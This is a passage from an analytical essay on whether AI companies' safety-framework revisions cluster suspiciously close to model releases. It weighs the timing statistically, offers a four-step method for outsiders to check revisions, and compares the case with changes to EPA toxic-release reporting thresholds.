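| 30 June 2026 | xAI | Mostly looser | Unknown | Unknown |
| 7 July 2026 | Naver 2.0 | Looser on test timing | Unknown | Unknown |
| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | Looser | Claude Opus 5 | 16 |

At least nine of the 20 revisions came 16 days or less before a release, but this could be a coincidence because companies release models so often. If a company releases a model every 48 days, a randomly chosen date has a one in three chance (16/48) of falling within the 16 days before a release. At that rate, about seven of the 20 revisions would fall in that period by chance, and nine or more would do so 19% of the time.

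This comparison is rough. Companies released models less often in 2024 and 2025. With a release every 120 days, the chance would be only 13%, which makes the early gaps more striking. But the 16-day window matches the longest of the nine close gaps, and choosing it after seeing the gaps exaggerates the pattern. The result also depends on what counts as a major release. If the experimental Gemini 2.0 Pro does not count, Google's one-day gap becomes the 49 days until Gemini 2.5 Pro.

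The three one-day gaps are harder to attribute to chance, since a random date falls one day before a release only once in 48. At least some of these companies probably planned to publish the framework alongside the model. They could have had a good reason, because a system card reports results under the framework and the company may want the current edition to be public by then. Meta's revision, published the day before Muse Spark was released, softened a ban on release but also added 57 commitments. Anthropic's largest loosening, in version 3.0, came at least five weeks before its next release.

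Changes to Anthropic's compliance framework coincide even more closely with its releases. Anthropic changed the framework's thresholds on 8 June 2026, the day before it released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and on 24 July, the day it released Claude Opus 5. Both times it had already made the changes in its voluntary policy, so the timing of the framework changes probably reflects legal preparation for a release. The dates of the policy changes are better evidence about Anthropic's motives.

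Some duties begin when a company develops a model or uses it internally, so the public release date can also be the wrong date to check. Outsiders seldom know when development or internal use begins. A revision made five weeks before a release may have come just before employees started using the model.

### How far timing should change a reader's mind

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine the evidence. In this invented example, a company loosens a threshold shortly before a release and publishes a full redline with its reasons. The reader starts with even odds that the company made the change to avoid triggering the threshold. The reader judges the timing three times as likely if that was the motive, and the redline with reasons half as likely. The new odds are

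1 × 3 × ½ = 1.5

or 3 to 2, which is a probability of 60%.

One in three randomly chosen dates falls within 16 days of a release, so a revision's timing can raise the odds that it was evasive by at most a factor of three. The factor reaches three only if companies always make evasive changes in that window. If companies with innocent motives also publish 60% of their revisions then, the factor is at most 1/0.6, or 1.67, and the probability of evasion falls to 45%. With the original factors, a reader who starts at 20% instead of 50% ends at 27%.

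The calculation treats the timing and the redline as independent of each other once the motive is known. They may not be, since a company rushing to release a model might also have less time to explain its changes.

Checking the newest model against the old wording can matter much more than either. Suppose the model is below both the old and new thresholds, and the reader judges this a tenth as likely if the company was avoiding a trigger as if it was not. The 60% probability that the company was avoiding a trigger then drops to 13%. If the model would instead have crossed the old threshold but not the new one, and the reader judges that four times as likely if the company was avoiding a trigger, the 60% rises to 86%.

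### How to check a revision

An outsider can check a revision in four steps, though private information limits each of them.

1. Compare the two texts, starting with the old one. A reader who starts with the new text will easily miss what is gone, and the companies' accounts often don't help. Zhu found that they failed to clearly announce 23 of 31 removals and six of eight moves to another document or section. His public collection of framework texts has a digital fingerprint for each file, so readers can tell whether a company has replaced it. But outsiders can't compare texts that a company has withdrawn and nobody has saved, or see unpublished triggers such as Google's alert thresholds. They may also miss a change in how the company interprets the same words.

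2. Judge the newest model under the old wording, using its system card. This is easiest if the threshold meets a test from UK government guidance that Pistillo quotes, which is that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" whether a model has reached it. Many thresholds fail that test. Pistillo's example is "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons in OpenAI's first framework, a phrase that reasonable people could read differently. Outsiders also lack the same information as the company, which may withhold hazardous results and publish nothing about a model it uses only internally.

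3. Check what the company would have had to do under each version. A company has a strong reason to avoid a threshold that would block a release, and little reason to avoid one that requires a memo. Outsiders can sometimes see whether a company has delayed a model or filtered its answers, but they can't usually inspect its security or internal monitoring.

4. Look for outside review. Reviewers may be able to see the test results and safeguards that the public can't. It matters who chose them, what they saw, and whether they could publish a disagreement. Redactions and confidentiality terms can still hide the evidence behind their conclusions. Employees are another possible check, and in March 2026 Anthropic published a policy that expanded its channels for reporting violations and let staff ask about possible ones informally. Outsiders may never hear about those reports.

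Anthropic revised its novel weapons threshold in May 2026. An outsider can compare the two texts and apply the old wording to Mythos 5, but the main question left open is how bad a weapon the model could help with. Anthropic planned wider safeguards for a model that reached the threshold but no ban on release, so it had some reason to avoid a crossing, though less than a ban would have given it. A reviewer with the test results might be able to tell how bad the weapon could be, but the policy did not require a review.

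### A comparison with toxic chemicals

Outsiders can learn much more when a threshold is a number and thousands of facilities report against it, as in environmental reporting. Congress established the US Toxics Release Inventory, a public database, after a fatal chemical accident in Bhopal, India. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *2001 Toxics Release Inventory Public Data Release*, a covered facility with at least ten full-time employees generally has to report on a listed chemical if it manufactures or processes more than 25,000 pounds of it in a year, or otherwise uses more than 10,000 pounds.

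EPA (2001) lowered these thresholds to 100 pounds for lead and lead compounds, except for lead in stainless steel, brass and bronze. The new threshold applied to releases in 2001. Reported lead releases that year rose from 374 million to 443 million pounds, an 18% increase that EPA (2003) attributed to the new threshold. In California, 600 facilities reported lead releases, up from 107, and the amount they reported rose from 5 million to 7.3 million pounds, according to the Los Angeles Times (2003).

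If California's original 107 facilities released as much lead as before, the 493 new ones released about 4,700 pounds each, a tenth of the average for the original group. The old thresholds had excluded most of the facilities but less than a third of the lead. The increase in reported lead did not mean that pollution had got worse. Similarly, a developer that lowers a capability threshold may report more crossings even if its models have not become more dangerous.

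A fixed threshold can also distort trends. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know*, used Massachusetts data to study how reporting thresholds affect the conclusions people draw from reported data. For example, if a facility cuts its use of a chemical from 10,100 to 9,900 pounds, it no longer has to report, and the reported total falls by all of that facility's releases. OpenAI's framework has had a similar gap since the company dropped its Low and Medium levels, because a model just below High no longer gets a level.

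In December 2006 EPA loosened the reporting rules for most other chemicals. Facilities with small amounts of waste could already file a short certificate, Form A, instead of the detailed Form R. EPA raised the limit for using Form A from 500 to 5,000 pounds of total waste per year. It also quadrupled the amount facilities could release without giving details, to 2,000 pounds, according to testimony from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. EPA's *Toxics Release Inventory Burden Reduction Final Rule* (2006) justified the changes as a way to reduce the burden on facilities and encourage recycling and treatment.

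GAO estimated that more than 3,500 facilities could stop reporting details, which would affect over 22,000 of nearly 90,000 reports. EPA had estimated that the rule would affect reporting on less than 1% of the pounds released nationwide. Both estimates could be right, because a quarter of the reports might cover very little of the pollution. GAO objected that the national total hid the effects on individual communities. Both agencies were estimating what the rule allowed, while the figures for lead come from reports that facilities filed.

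GAO's *Toxic Chemical Releases* (2007) suggested that Congress consider reversing the rule unless EPA analysed its costs and benefits properly. Congress nullified the rule in March 2009, and EPA restored the old requirements the next month.

GAO could estimate the effect of the 2006 rule without knowing EPA's motives, because the limits were in pounds and the inventory already contained tens of thousands of reports. An AI developer writes its own thresholds, often without a common unit, and may have only a few models near any one threshold. A reviewer could still do a smaller version of GAO's analysis by applying the old and new wording to the developer's recent models, but would need their unpublished test results.
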